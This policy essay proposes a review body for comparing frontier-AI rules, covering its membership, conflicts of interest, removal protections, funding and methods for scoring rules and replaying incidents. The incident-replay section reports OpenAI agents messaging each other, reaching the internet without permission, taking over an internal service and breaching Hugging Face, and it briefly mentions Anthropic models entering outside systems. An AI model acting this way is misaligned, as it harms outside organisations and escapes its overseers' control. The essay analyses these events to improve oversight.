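Suppose a model behaves strangely for six weeks before its developer reports an incident. An AI engineer can work out from the logs whether staff should have noticed sooner. A specialist in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy changed, can judge whether developers with a three-day deadline do better because of the deadline or because they were already more careful. A lawyer can determine when the reporting deadline started to run, and an economist can estimate what faster reporting costs and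 whether small developers bear more of it.

The body needs safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power, who have spent their careers learning from accidents too rare for reliable statistics. They know which near misses deserve an investigation, and how staff behave when they could lose their jobs for reporting a problem. The body also needs people who know the groups that AI failures hurt. A hospital manager who has run wards without computers after a cyberattack knows how many hours of warning would have helped, which is hard to learn from a developer's records.

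The body could hire or consult experts for some of this knowledge, but its voting members collectively need enough of it to challenge the staff. A panel without a statistician, for example, couldn't properly check the work of the statisticians it hires. Independent AI engineers will be the hardest experts to find.

### Conflicts of interest

Most people with recent experience of training frontier models work for a few developers, used to work for them or might want to. Many outside experts depend on the same companies for access. Kalkar and colleagues point out that external evaluators usually get access because a developer has invited or is paying them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten the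 evaluators' independence.

Members of the wider expert community can also have conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside audits of developers. Several of its nearly 50 contributors work for organisations that evaluate frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if governments required more audits. That is no reason to dismiss the paper, and a review body that excluded everyone with such a conflict would struggle to find members who understood the evidence. The body has to manage these conflicts instead, and each of the usual remedies has a weakness.

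**Recusal** means that a member stays out of decisions that affect their own interests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) long relied on it for its scientific advisers. According to Midpage (2020), a legal database, scientists with EPA grants could serve on its committees if they took no part in matters that would specially affect those grants. Recusal works well for decisions about a single grant or company but badly for general rules, such as reporting deadlines. These rules affect every developer, so a member with shares in one of them would have to sit out most of the body's work.

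**Divestment** requires members to sell those shares before taking office. This can be expensive for engineers whose wealth is mostly in one private company, which may also restrict when they can sell. US tax law lets executive-branch officials defer the tax on assets they must sell to avoid a conflict of interest. Congress would need to extend that relief to a review body outside the executive branch. Otherwise, the engineers with the most recent experience would face the largest tax bills for joining.

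**Cooling-off periods** require a gap between working in the industry and serving on the body. Brundage and colleagues want them for auditors moving in either direction. The gap after serving matters at least as much as the one before, since a member who hopes for a job with a developer next year has a reason to be lenient now. But long gaps also mean that members know less about current industry practice. For example, an engineer who left a developer in December 2024 has never worked there under California's incident-reporting law. A reasonable compromise would be two years before joining the body and one year after leaving it, with the body paying part of a former member's salary during that year.

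Secondments can bring in newer knowledge. A secondee works for the body for a fixed period and then returns to their employer, such as a public testing laboratory, a university or a developer. The body should pay the secondee's salary itself. Secondees from developers could explain how training runs and monitoring systems work, but they should not draft findings, because findings about a rule affect the company they will return to.

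The last remedy is to separate the technical staff from the voting members. Staff engineers would examine the evidence and publish their analysis under their own names, and the members would decide what it implied about the rules. If the members disagreed with the staff, readers could see where. But members may come to depend on staff summaries, so at least two of them should be able to check the engineering themselves.

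### Reserved seats and the Clean Air committee

A founding law can reserve seats for particular kinds of people or let the appointer choose members freely. Congress created the US Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee in 1977 to review the science behind the EPA's national air quality standards. The Clean Air Act requires its seven members to include at least one member of the National Academy of Sciences, one physician and one representative of state air pollution agencies. The EPA Administrator, who sets the standards, still appoints all seven.

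Committee members sometimes challenged the agency even under this arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*, written while the EPA was finishing a round of reviews in 2008, reports that members, drawn largely from universities and private research institutes, had sharply criticised several of its decisions. Their advice also has legal weight, which gives administrations a reason to care who is appointed. The complaint in *Young v. EPA* (2021), a lawsuit over the agency's science committees, argues that the EPA must engage with these committees even though the law calls them advisory.

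In October 2017 the EPA replaced recusal with a ban on committee members who currently held EPA grants. The concern behind the ban was real, since scientists who depend on an agency's money may hesitate to criticise it. But the ban exempted state, tribal and local grantees (Midpage, 2019) and did not apply to research money from industry. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) summarises briefs arguing that the ban would remove the best-qualified people. EPA grants are very competitive, so the winners are likely to be leaders in their fields, and the agency directs the money at new questions that few other scientists have studied.

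The ban ended in April 2020, after about two and a half years, when a federal court in New York vacated it. In the same month, an appeals court in Washington found that the EPA had not reasonably explained its change of policy. The New York ruling did not make the agency reopen the membership of any committee, according to the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*. Appointments the EPA had made under the ban could therefore outlast it.

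A law on AI rules could repeat the same mistake by excluding anyone who had ever taken a developer's money, which would leave the body with few engineers. It could also do so by excluding researchers with government grants, which would leave mainly people whom industry had paid. The founding law should therefore treat all sources of money the same way and set a minimum size and a cutoff date for the payments that count.

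Later administrations changed the Clean Air committee by dismissing its members. In 2021 EPA Administrator Michael Regan removed the Trump appointees and then brought two back, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. He did not bring back Louis Anthony Cox, a consultant and former chair who had allegedly taken money from a major oil lobbying group for his research. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the committee and of the EPA's larger Science Advisory Board. Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?* reported that some had two or three years left in their terms.

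The Clean Air committee then had no members for more than a year. In March 2026 the agency named seven, with Cox as chair again. The list in EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) includes two state agency employees, a consultant statistician, and employees of the steelmaker Nucor and of Orion Engineered Carbons. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that academic researchers usually fill most of the seats, but that none were chosen this time, although many had been nominated.

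The new members include a retina surgeon, who fills the seat the law reserves for a physician, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *EPA Appoints New CASAC*. The law does not require the physician to have any experience of lung disease or epidemiology, though a surgeon may well have useful things to say about air pollution. A review body's seat for "an AI expert" could just as easily go to someone with no experience of frontier training runs.

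The EPA's April 2026 appointments to its Science Advisory Board did not follow this pattern. Of the 37 new members, 21 came from universities and five from industry, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). The article also describes a cycle of administrations purging each other's boards. Borst (2026), in *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*, reports that two advocacy groups are regrouping former advisers to continue their work. These advisers can still publish their views on air standards, but the EPA has no legal duty to consult them. An AI review body that regrouped outside government would also lose its right to see developers' records.

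Reserved seats are better than open appointment if the law defines each one by work the person has done, such as "has led a published evaluation of a policy's effects". Open appointment does make it easier to keep up with the useful specialities in AI, which change quickly. An outside institution, such as the National Academies, could draw up a shortlist of three for each reserved seat. The law should also limit the number of insiders, as the statute behind the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does. Exactly two of the five members of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, must be or have been certified public accountants. If a seat on the AI body stayed empty for 90 days, the power to fill it should pass to someone else, so that nobody could stop the body from working by not appointing anyone.

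### Terms, removal and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Fixed terms protect members only if the terms end at different times and nobody can cut them short. The seven Clean Air members all serve from 2026 to 2028, so one Administrator could replace the entire committee without dismissing anyone. Staggered terms prevent this. If nine members served six-year terms and three seats came up every two years, one appointing official could fill six seats in four years, a majority. With nine-year terms and one seat a year, the same official could fill only four. If the legislature let the body expire, any remaining terms would end with it.

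In the United States, protection against dismissal is now much harder to provide. In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies are executive, and that the president must be able to remove the people who use them. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection.

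The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that the ruling appears to leave similar protections at dozens of other agencies on "precarious legal footing". The NTSB's may be among those at risk, because the board also decides appeals from pilots and mariners. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the central bank's distinct history, but a new AI body could hardly claim a similar one.

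Sunstein's workaround for his AI commission is to have the president publicly promise to respect its members' protection from removal. He concedes that nobody could enforce the promise. It might make a dismissal more politically damaging, but a review body would need protection most when a president was willing to accept that damage.

**A body serving Congress.** In the ruling, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own functions, as long as it does not impose them on the president. He also cited an earlier case that separates the power to sue from investigative and informative powers, which can count as aids to Congress. Comparing rules and reporting the results fits that description far better than the FTC's work does.

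Access to evidence is the difficult part. The body could request documents without constitutional trouble, and if it issued subpoenas, it could argue that it was gathering facts for Congress. But if it sued a developer that refused to comply, it would be using a power that the Supreme Court places at the core of executive authority. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring developers by statute to provide records and letting the Justice Department enforce the requirement. A congressional committee could also issue subpoenas on the body's behalf. The committee should have its own power to go to court, because an administration that disliked the body could stop the Justice Department from acting.

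The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission is a useful precedent for appointing the members of an AI review body. It advises Congress on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and the Comptroller General appoints its 17 members. The president nominates the Comptroller General, but by statute only Congress can remove that official. A president might still attempt a removal. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, a presidential appointee who runs an institution that serves Congress.

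**A state body.** *Slaughter* concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution and does not govern how a state protects its own officials from removal. Pennsylvania's regulatory review commission has five members, one chosen by the governor and one by each of the four party leaders in the legislature. California could set up an AI review body the same way. It would have good access to reports filed in Sacramento, but it could not compel federal agencies to share theirs, and developers might argue that a federal law overrides its demands for records.

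**A private foundation.** Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for a body outside government, citing the history of international accounting standards. The accounting profession set up a standards committee in 1973, which operated as a club until the US securities regulator refused to recognise its rules. In 2001 its reformed board separated from the industry that paid for it. Members became full-time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board, but nothing else.

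Gadinis wants a board like the accounting board to write safety standards for AI, with auditors to check compliance. A review body would have to be separate from that board, but it could copy the way the accounting board's members are appointed and paid. Gadinis overstates the law when he writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, since the Court expressly left open the question of bodies that exercise no executive power. The main weakness of a review body set up as a foundation is that it would depend on voluntary access unless a statute gave it a right to more.

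A body serving Congress looks like the best choice for federal rules, because it can combine protected members with a legal means of obtaining evidence. Procedural rules could strengthen it. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums, meaning a minimum number of members who must be present, and supermajority votes that would require some support from the minority party. Both can limit one party's control, but they can also slow an agency or stop it from acting. A body that only reports would do better with a low quorum, members who stay until their successors arrive, and published dissents.

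### Who pays

The simplest source of money is an annual appropriation, in which the legislature votes funds each year. This makes the body answerable to elected politicians, but it also lets them close the body by ending its funding, without repealing its founding law. Congress did this in 1995 to the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology since the 1970s. An appropriation covering several years would give an AI review body some protection, though a later Congress could still cancel the money.

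A **compulsory levy** makes the regulated industry pay. The PCAOB charges an annual fee to public companies, roughly in proportion to their market value, and to brokers and dealers. Most of the money comes from the audit firms' clients, and all of it is compulsory, so an auditor who dislikes an inspection cannot reduce the board's income by withdrawing a contribution. Sunstein also raises the possibility that the law could require AI companies to fund his commission, but leaves the question open.

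The compulsory levy does not make the PCAOB independent of the government, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget and appoints and can remove its members. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, and his successor left at its request in 2025. A levy for an AI review body would therefore need a formula set in statute, so that nobody could use the annual budget to punish the body.

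A levy of 0.02 percent on developers' revenue would raise $30 million a year if the developers it covered earned $150 billion between them, which might pay for nine members and a technical staff. Basing the fee partly on training compute would bring in laboratories with little revenue. Because there are so few large developers, the body would need a reserve of perhaps one year's spending in case one of them merged or failed. A federal agency should collect the money, because collecting compulsory payments from companies looks like an executive power, which a body serving Congress should avoid.

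The EPA and the motor industry have typically each paid about half of the core budget of the Health Effects Institute, a Boston non-profit that has funded research on air pollution since 1980. The two funders often disagree about regulation, so each has a reason to check that the institute doesn't favour the other.

The institute also divides its scientific work between two committees. The research committee chooses and oversees studies. The review committee, which has no part in either task, examines the final reports and publishes its commentary with them. The people who backed a study therefore do not also decide how convincing it is. An AI review body could do the same, with one group commissioning comparisons from universities and another judging them.

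Some of the institute's research has examined whether air-quality rules worked, which makes it one of the bodies most similar to an AI review body. Dublin banned the sale of bituminous coal in 1990, and a 2002 study found that deaths from heart and circulatory disease then fell by about 10 percent. The institute later funded a new analysis by several of the same researchers, published in 2013, which compared Dublin with parts of Ireland without a ban. These deaths had been falling there too, so the researchers could no longer attribute the decline to the ban, although they still found a drop in deaths from respiratory disease. The institute published a result that weakened the case for a popular rule, and an AI body's funding should leave it free to do the same.

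The voluntary half of this model would be riskier in AI, because it would come from a few companies, any of which could stop paying after a report it disliked. Combining a compulsory levy with a multi-year appropriation would keep the benefit of two kinds of funder without letting developers withhold their share.

### The UN panel's independence

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. Its funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named these funders without saying how much each gave or on what conditions. They also found no declarations of individual members' interests.

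The critics apply the same scrutiny to governments. Member states appoint the panel from a shortlist drawn up by the Secretary-General, and its secretariat sits in a UN office that has its own policies to promote. The critics say it is unclear whether governments can filter the panel's reports or whether the panel sets its own agenda.

Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture and that they do not doubt the members' integrity. The panel's members also serve in a personal capacity, and the panel has disclosed its donors. These are fair points, but they give outsiders no way to check a conclusion that suits a funder. The critics disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

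According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes members' declarations of interest in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. A public database is the better choice for AI, where a single shareholding can be worth more than a member's lifetime salary. Tucker and colleagues also want a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal, pooled funding that does not tie one donor to particular work, and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat.

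Their most useful criticism is that the panel relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, even though it warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. An AI review body would have the same problem even if every member were independent, because developers hold most of the logs. The body should state who produced each important piece of evidence and whether anyone else has checked it.

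### A specimen membership of nine

The membership below would suit a US body that serves Congress. The Comptroller General would appoint members from shortlists drawn up by outside organizations. All nine members would sell any shares in developers and publish their interests. The last column lists the extra condition for each seat.

| Seat | Why the body needs it | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
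| Former frontier AI engineer | Can tell from training records and logs what a developer could have noticed, and when | Left the industry at least two years ago |
| AI security researcher from a university or public laboratory | Can check engineering claims without relying on a former insider | No current research money from developers |
| Specialist in causal inference | Judges whether a rule caused the differences between developers | No part in earlier evaluations of the same rules |
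| Epidemiologist or other expert in counting rare events | Can tell a rise in harm from a rise in reporting | No consulting for developers |
| Safety engineer from aviation, rail or nuclear power | Knows how to learn from near misses and how reporting systems fail | No plans to sell safety services to developers |
| Lawyer who has enforced regulations | Works out what each rule requires and where companies can avoid it | Did not draft a rule under review |
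| Economist of regulation and competition | Estimates costs, including those that keep small developers out | Publishes a list of past clients |
| Manager from a hospital, power grid or other essential service | Knows what warnings an organisation can act on during an attack or failure | Employer has no partnership with a developer |
| Advocate with casework experience among consumers or workers | Brings in harms that rarely reach an official report | Organisation publishes its donors |

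Only two seats go to AI specialists, partly because conflicts of interest are most common among them and partly because much of the work consists of comparing groups, costs and legal duties. Two seats go to statisticians because one statistician alone would have the final say on the body's most contested calculations. The essential-service manager and the advocate would represent different people, since a power company and a worker who lost a job to a faulty AI system may want different things from the same rule. The legislature should decide how much weight to give each concern.

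Developers could reasonably object that nobody on this list knows the practical details of working under the rules. The body should therefore let them correct factual errors in a draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same right for companies under audit, with safeguards against influence on the conclusions. Giving developers a voting seat would create a conflict of interest, because the holder would be comparing rules that cost their employer money.

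The chair should be one of the seven members from outside AI, so that the most public role does not go to someone with former colleagues at the developers. Five members would form a quorum. The terms of the two AI specialists should end at least four years apart, because a body that lost both at once would have to rely on its own staff's account of the engineering.

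## Comparing rules before results exist

A new review body would have almost no outcomes to study, since even the oldest US state law on frontier AI has been in force for less than a year. In the meantime, it could score the text of each rule against a list of criteria, work out how a past incident would have unfolded under several rules, or commission experiments on the practices the rules require.

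### Scoring the text of a rule

In text scoring, raters assess the current version of each rule against a list of criteria. For each criterion, they find the relevant passage, score it and write down their reasons. The result is a profile of what each rule requires on paper.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the voluntary safety frameworks that twelve AI companies had published. It adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups. On each criterion, a company scored between 0 percent, for no mention, and 100 percent, for the highest possible standard. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider".

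The scores were low. The table shows six of the twelve companies.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Cohere | Median of all twelve | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 7% | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
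| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 8% | 18% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted the best-scoring provision any company had written for each criterion. It is the study's most useful number for a rule-maker because at least one company has already accepted each of those provisions. The gap between the ceiling and companies' actual scores is widest in governance. For example, Anthropic scored 75 percent for describing an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. A legislator who wanted to require such an executive could cite Anthropic as a precedent.

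For other gaps, the companies had no precedent to copy. None scored above 10 percent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and all twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar instrument for governments. It covers seven countries and the European Union, and has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, the rights of affected people, and social and economic benefit. Raters score each sub-criterion from 1 (a search finds no provision) to 5 (the provision is fully specified). If the documents are missing or nobody can translate them reliably, the item is "not scorable" and does not count toward the average, so a country does not lose points just because its laws are hard to obtain.

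The unit of comparison is everything a government has officially adopted by a cutoff date, including laws, strategies, guidance and budgets. Raters must fix this list before scoring so that they can't add a document later to improve a weak result.

Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet published scores for any country. In their one illustration, on legal force, the EU and South Korea would each earn a 5 for their AI statutes and Singapore would earn a 2 for detailed but voluntary guidance. They stress that these scores do not indicate which approach is better.

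The framework's default settings would also suit the United States badly, because they exclude state and provincial law unless the raters declare a wider scope in advance. A default score would therefore omit the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which are the country's main binding rules on frontier AI.

### Agreement between raters and the choice of weights

Scores like these are worth comparing only if different people would score the same text similarly. The obvious check is the share of items on which two raters agree, but this can mislead when most provisions are absent. Suppose two raters each check a text against 100 criteria and find ten provisions, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 items, including 85 where neither found a provision, yet each found only half of the provisions the other found.

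Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Two raters who each marked ten of 100 items at random would agree on 82 of them on average. The raters in the example beat chance by 8 points out of a possible 18, for a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend a weighted version, which treats a disagreement between scores of 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5. Raters must compute kappa before they discuss their differences, and the original scores stay on the record.

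In the study by Stelling and colleagues, one researcher first scored three of the four groups of criteria and a second scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably removed many mistakes, but reviewers who can see the first score tend to stay near it, so their agreement is weak evidence that a new team would reach the same scores. The published reasoning partly makes up for this, because a company that disputes a score can point to the relevant passage. The reasoning runs to more than 100,000 words and covers all 780 pairs of company and criterion, with quotations.

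Raters can also have conflicts of interest. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, the non-profit where they worked, helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. A public body should go further and bar anyone who helped draft a rule from scoring it.

Even when reviewers agree on every score, the weights they choose can change which company ranks first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34 to 33 when each of the four groups counts for a quarter. If governance counted for 15 percent and the other three groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead by 33 to 32. Neither set of weights is wrong, since they reflect different views of how much it matters who makes decisions inside a company.

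Equal weights can also hide a choice about which criteria matter more. Prabhakar and colleagues give each of their five categories 20 percent of the total and divide it equally among the criteria inside. Feasibility has six criteria and social and economic benefit has five, so enforceability counts for 3.3 percent of the total and economic growth for 4 percent. Legal force is one of at least four items within enforceability, so it counts for less than 1 percent. Turning a voluntary code into a statute would therefore barely change the total. For example, raising Singapore's 2 on legal force to South Korea's 5 would add at most 0.025 points on a five-point scale.

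They do require raters to report results by category and to test other weights before treating a small difference as real. A review body would do better to publish no total score. Readers who wanted a ranking could apply their own weights to the category scores.

### Why a good text can change nothing

A rule can be clear, detailed and binding and still have no effect. It might require what every developer already does, set a threshold so high that no model reaches it, or fall to an agency with no staff to check compliance. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining danger thresholds even if those thresholds were too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

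Companies can also ignore what they wrote. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's test results, even though it had committed in its framework to share those results. Conversely, a company with careful habits but a thin document will score badly. AI Lab Watch, another public scorecard, considers a wider range of safety practices and gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind.

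Legal penalties can lead developers to write weaker frameworks. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating a framework the developer wrote, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company's lawyers may conclude that it is safest to promise little. Public scores encourage more specific commitments, because vague language lowers a score, but they reward good drafting rather than good conduct. Text scoring is therefore best at finding gaps, such as a reporting duty that doesn't say who should receive the report. Reviewers need an actual event to learn whether a duty would have mattered.

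### Replaying the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An incident replay needs the text of each rule and a dated account of what people knew and decided. The reviewer works out when each duty would have begun, what the developer would have owed and to whom, and whether anyone could have used the information in time. The output is a set of dates and a judgement about what might have changed.

The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a good test case because OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its agents did. The agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, were going through internal training and cybersecurity tests between May and July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible, though agents running on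 another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

The replay depends on a few dates, most of them from the technical report that OpenAI published alongside that account:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
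- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July.
- On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity. It connected this to Hugging Face the next day and told the company, then disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

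The table applies three reporting rules to these dates. It assumes that the research model was large enough to fall under each rule and that the events met each rule's definition of a reportable incident. A lawyer on the body's staff would have to check both assumptions first. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, but a replay can also test proposed rules.

| Rule | What would have been due, and to whom | Due date if the clock started on 27 June | Due date if it started on 20 July | Could it have changed the outcome? |
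|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Incident report to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 12 July | 4 August | Unlikely. Even the earlier date falls a day after the break-in began |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Incident report to the Commerce Department, which would administer the law | 30 June | 23 July | Possibly, on the earlier date, if officials had acted within 11 days |
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Serious incident report to the AI Office | 29 June to 12 July, by type of harm | 22 July to 4 August | Probably not, because the duty may not have covered the main model |

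The starting date affects the result more than the deadline does. If the reporting period had started on 26 May, both the three-day and the fifteen-day report would have reached officials at least a month before the break-in. If it had started on 20 July, both would have been too late. The shorter deadline helps only if the period started on 27 June or 5 July, and it helps little with the 5 July start. The three-day report would then have been due on 8 July, a day after testing resumed, and would probably have described a problem that OpenAI believed it had fixed.

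The FRONTIER Act's test of reasonable belief leaves room for dispute. OpenAI could argue that it had enough facts only on 20 July. A regulator could answer that the company as a whole knew enough on 27 June, when responders had already identified the agents' message board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the shutdown on 5 July did not know about the board. A rule that counted what any employee knew would have started the clock weeks earlier than one that counted only what managers knew.

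California's SB 53 raises a similar problem. A California State Assembly analysis describes the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", so the 15 days could begin before anyone at the company had noticed anything. A replay must use the statute's wording, because a paraphrase can move the due date by weeks. According to the California Legislature, the law also requires companies to report imminent threats to law enforcement within 24 hours. That rule would have helped only if somebody had recognised the threat, and the staff on duty on 27 June did not.

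The European result depends on a gap in coverage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies once a company has placed a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model. A reviewer would still have to ask whether GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market at the time, and whether its smaller part in the incident was enough to trigger the duty. California's law covers some unreleased models, since large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

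A report that arrives in time must also reach someone who can act on it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the Californian reports will have. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody might not have looked like one in June. Writing the report would more likely have helped indirectly, because managers would have had to ask colleagues what they had seen and might have learned of the May sighting before they let testing resume on 7 July.

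That restart is the most important decision in the timeline, and none of the three reporting duties requires outside approval for it. A replay can thus show that all the rules being compared fail to cover the same decision. But a different reporting rule might not have been enough. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN's scientific panel on AI as finding failures "in several layers at once", including monitoring and response. If several safeguards failed together, a reviewer who changes only one rule may overestimate its effect.

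The evidence is also weaker than the precise dates suggest, because the replay relies on OpenAI's own account for two of its most important dates, the May sighting and the discovery on 19 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They say that, apart from the removals they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they studied how the models behaved, and Redwood Research's copy of the report gives the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, which excludes both dates.

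California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the report gives the dates when companies learned of each incident and reported it, reviewers could replay many incidents rather than one.

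### Hindsight bias and the order of the test

Readers of OpenAI's timeline know how it ended, so the alert of 27 June can look like an obvious warning. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". To judge whether a rule should have required an earlier response, a reviewer needs to know how many similar alerts the staff saw that month. If there were 200 and only this one proved serious, a duty to report each one would have overwhelmed officials with false alarms.

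The reviewer can also bias the comparison unintentionally. Someone who already prefers a three-day deadline will tend to remember incidents in which twelve days made the difference, and to count the deadline from whichever date supports that preference. In the example above, the shorter deadline has the advantage if the count starts on 27 June, but not if it starts on 26 May.

The remedy is to set the test before choosing the incidents. The body would publish a protocol stating how it will select incidents, when each time limit starts and what counts as a chance to change the outcome. It might count only cases where a report was due at least five days before the first harm to an outsider and the recipient had the power to act. It would then collect every incident that meets the selection criteria. These should include events that ended without harm, because a sample of disasters cannot show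 how often a rule triggers false alarms.

Some of those cases will be found only if someone searches for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident has no effect until the company looks. Replaying those four incidents under a rule that required regular searches might show a larger benefit than any change to the length of the deadline.

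To measure the effect of hindsight, the body could also give half its readers a file on the OpenAI incident that stops on 27 June and the other half a file with the whole story, then ask both groups whether the company should have reported. If 80 percent of the readers who knew the outcome said yes and only 30 percent of the others did, most of the apparent clarity would come from hindsight. The body should use the answers from the readers who didn't know the outcome.

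Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly suggest that reviews of decisions inside AI companies should judge the decision and not its result. The reviewer asks whether staff disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. They compare judging by results to judging a surgeon by death rate, which the surgeon can keep low by turning away the sickest patients. An AI company judged only on incidents could likewise reduce them by running fewer difficult tests.

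### Testing how much access an auditor needs

Replay works for duties such as reporting, where the reviewer can count days. It works badly for rules about auditing or training, because nobody can work out on paper what an auditor with more access would have found. An experiment can test this directly. The review body would specify the experiment, and a university or public laboratory would run it.

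A blind auditing exercise from 2025 offers a design to copy. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues had teams with different levels of access look for a flaw that the organisers had planted in a model. The teams did not know what the flaw was, but the organisers did, so they could mark the teams' findings against a correct answer. Real audits rarely have a known answer, so an auditor who finds nothing may have examined a safe model or missed a dangerous one.

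The exercise was designed to study auditing techniques, but it can also be used to compare access rules. For example, the EU Code's evaluators and the FRONTIER Act's auditors would have different access. After the Hugging Face incident, METR set out what a thorough independent investigation would require. The main requirements, as listed by The Decoder, are that investigators run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. An experiment could treat each of these as a separate level of access to show, for instance, whether interviews add anything once auditors have the transcripts.

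The 2025 exercise was too small to settle such questions, and even eight teams would leave a lot to chance. Suppose four teams get deep access and four get limited access. If all four deep-access teams find the flaw and none of the others do, luck is an unlikely explanation, because only one in 70 random divisions of the teams would produce that result. But if three deep-access teams and one limited-access team find it, a gap at least that large would appear by luck about a quarter of the time. The most skilled team might also happen to get the best access. The organisers should therefore assign access by lot and have each team audit several models under different conditions.

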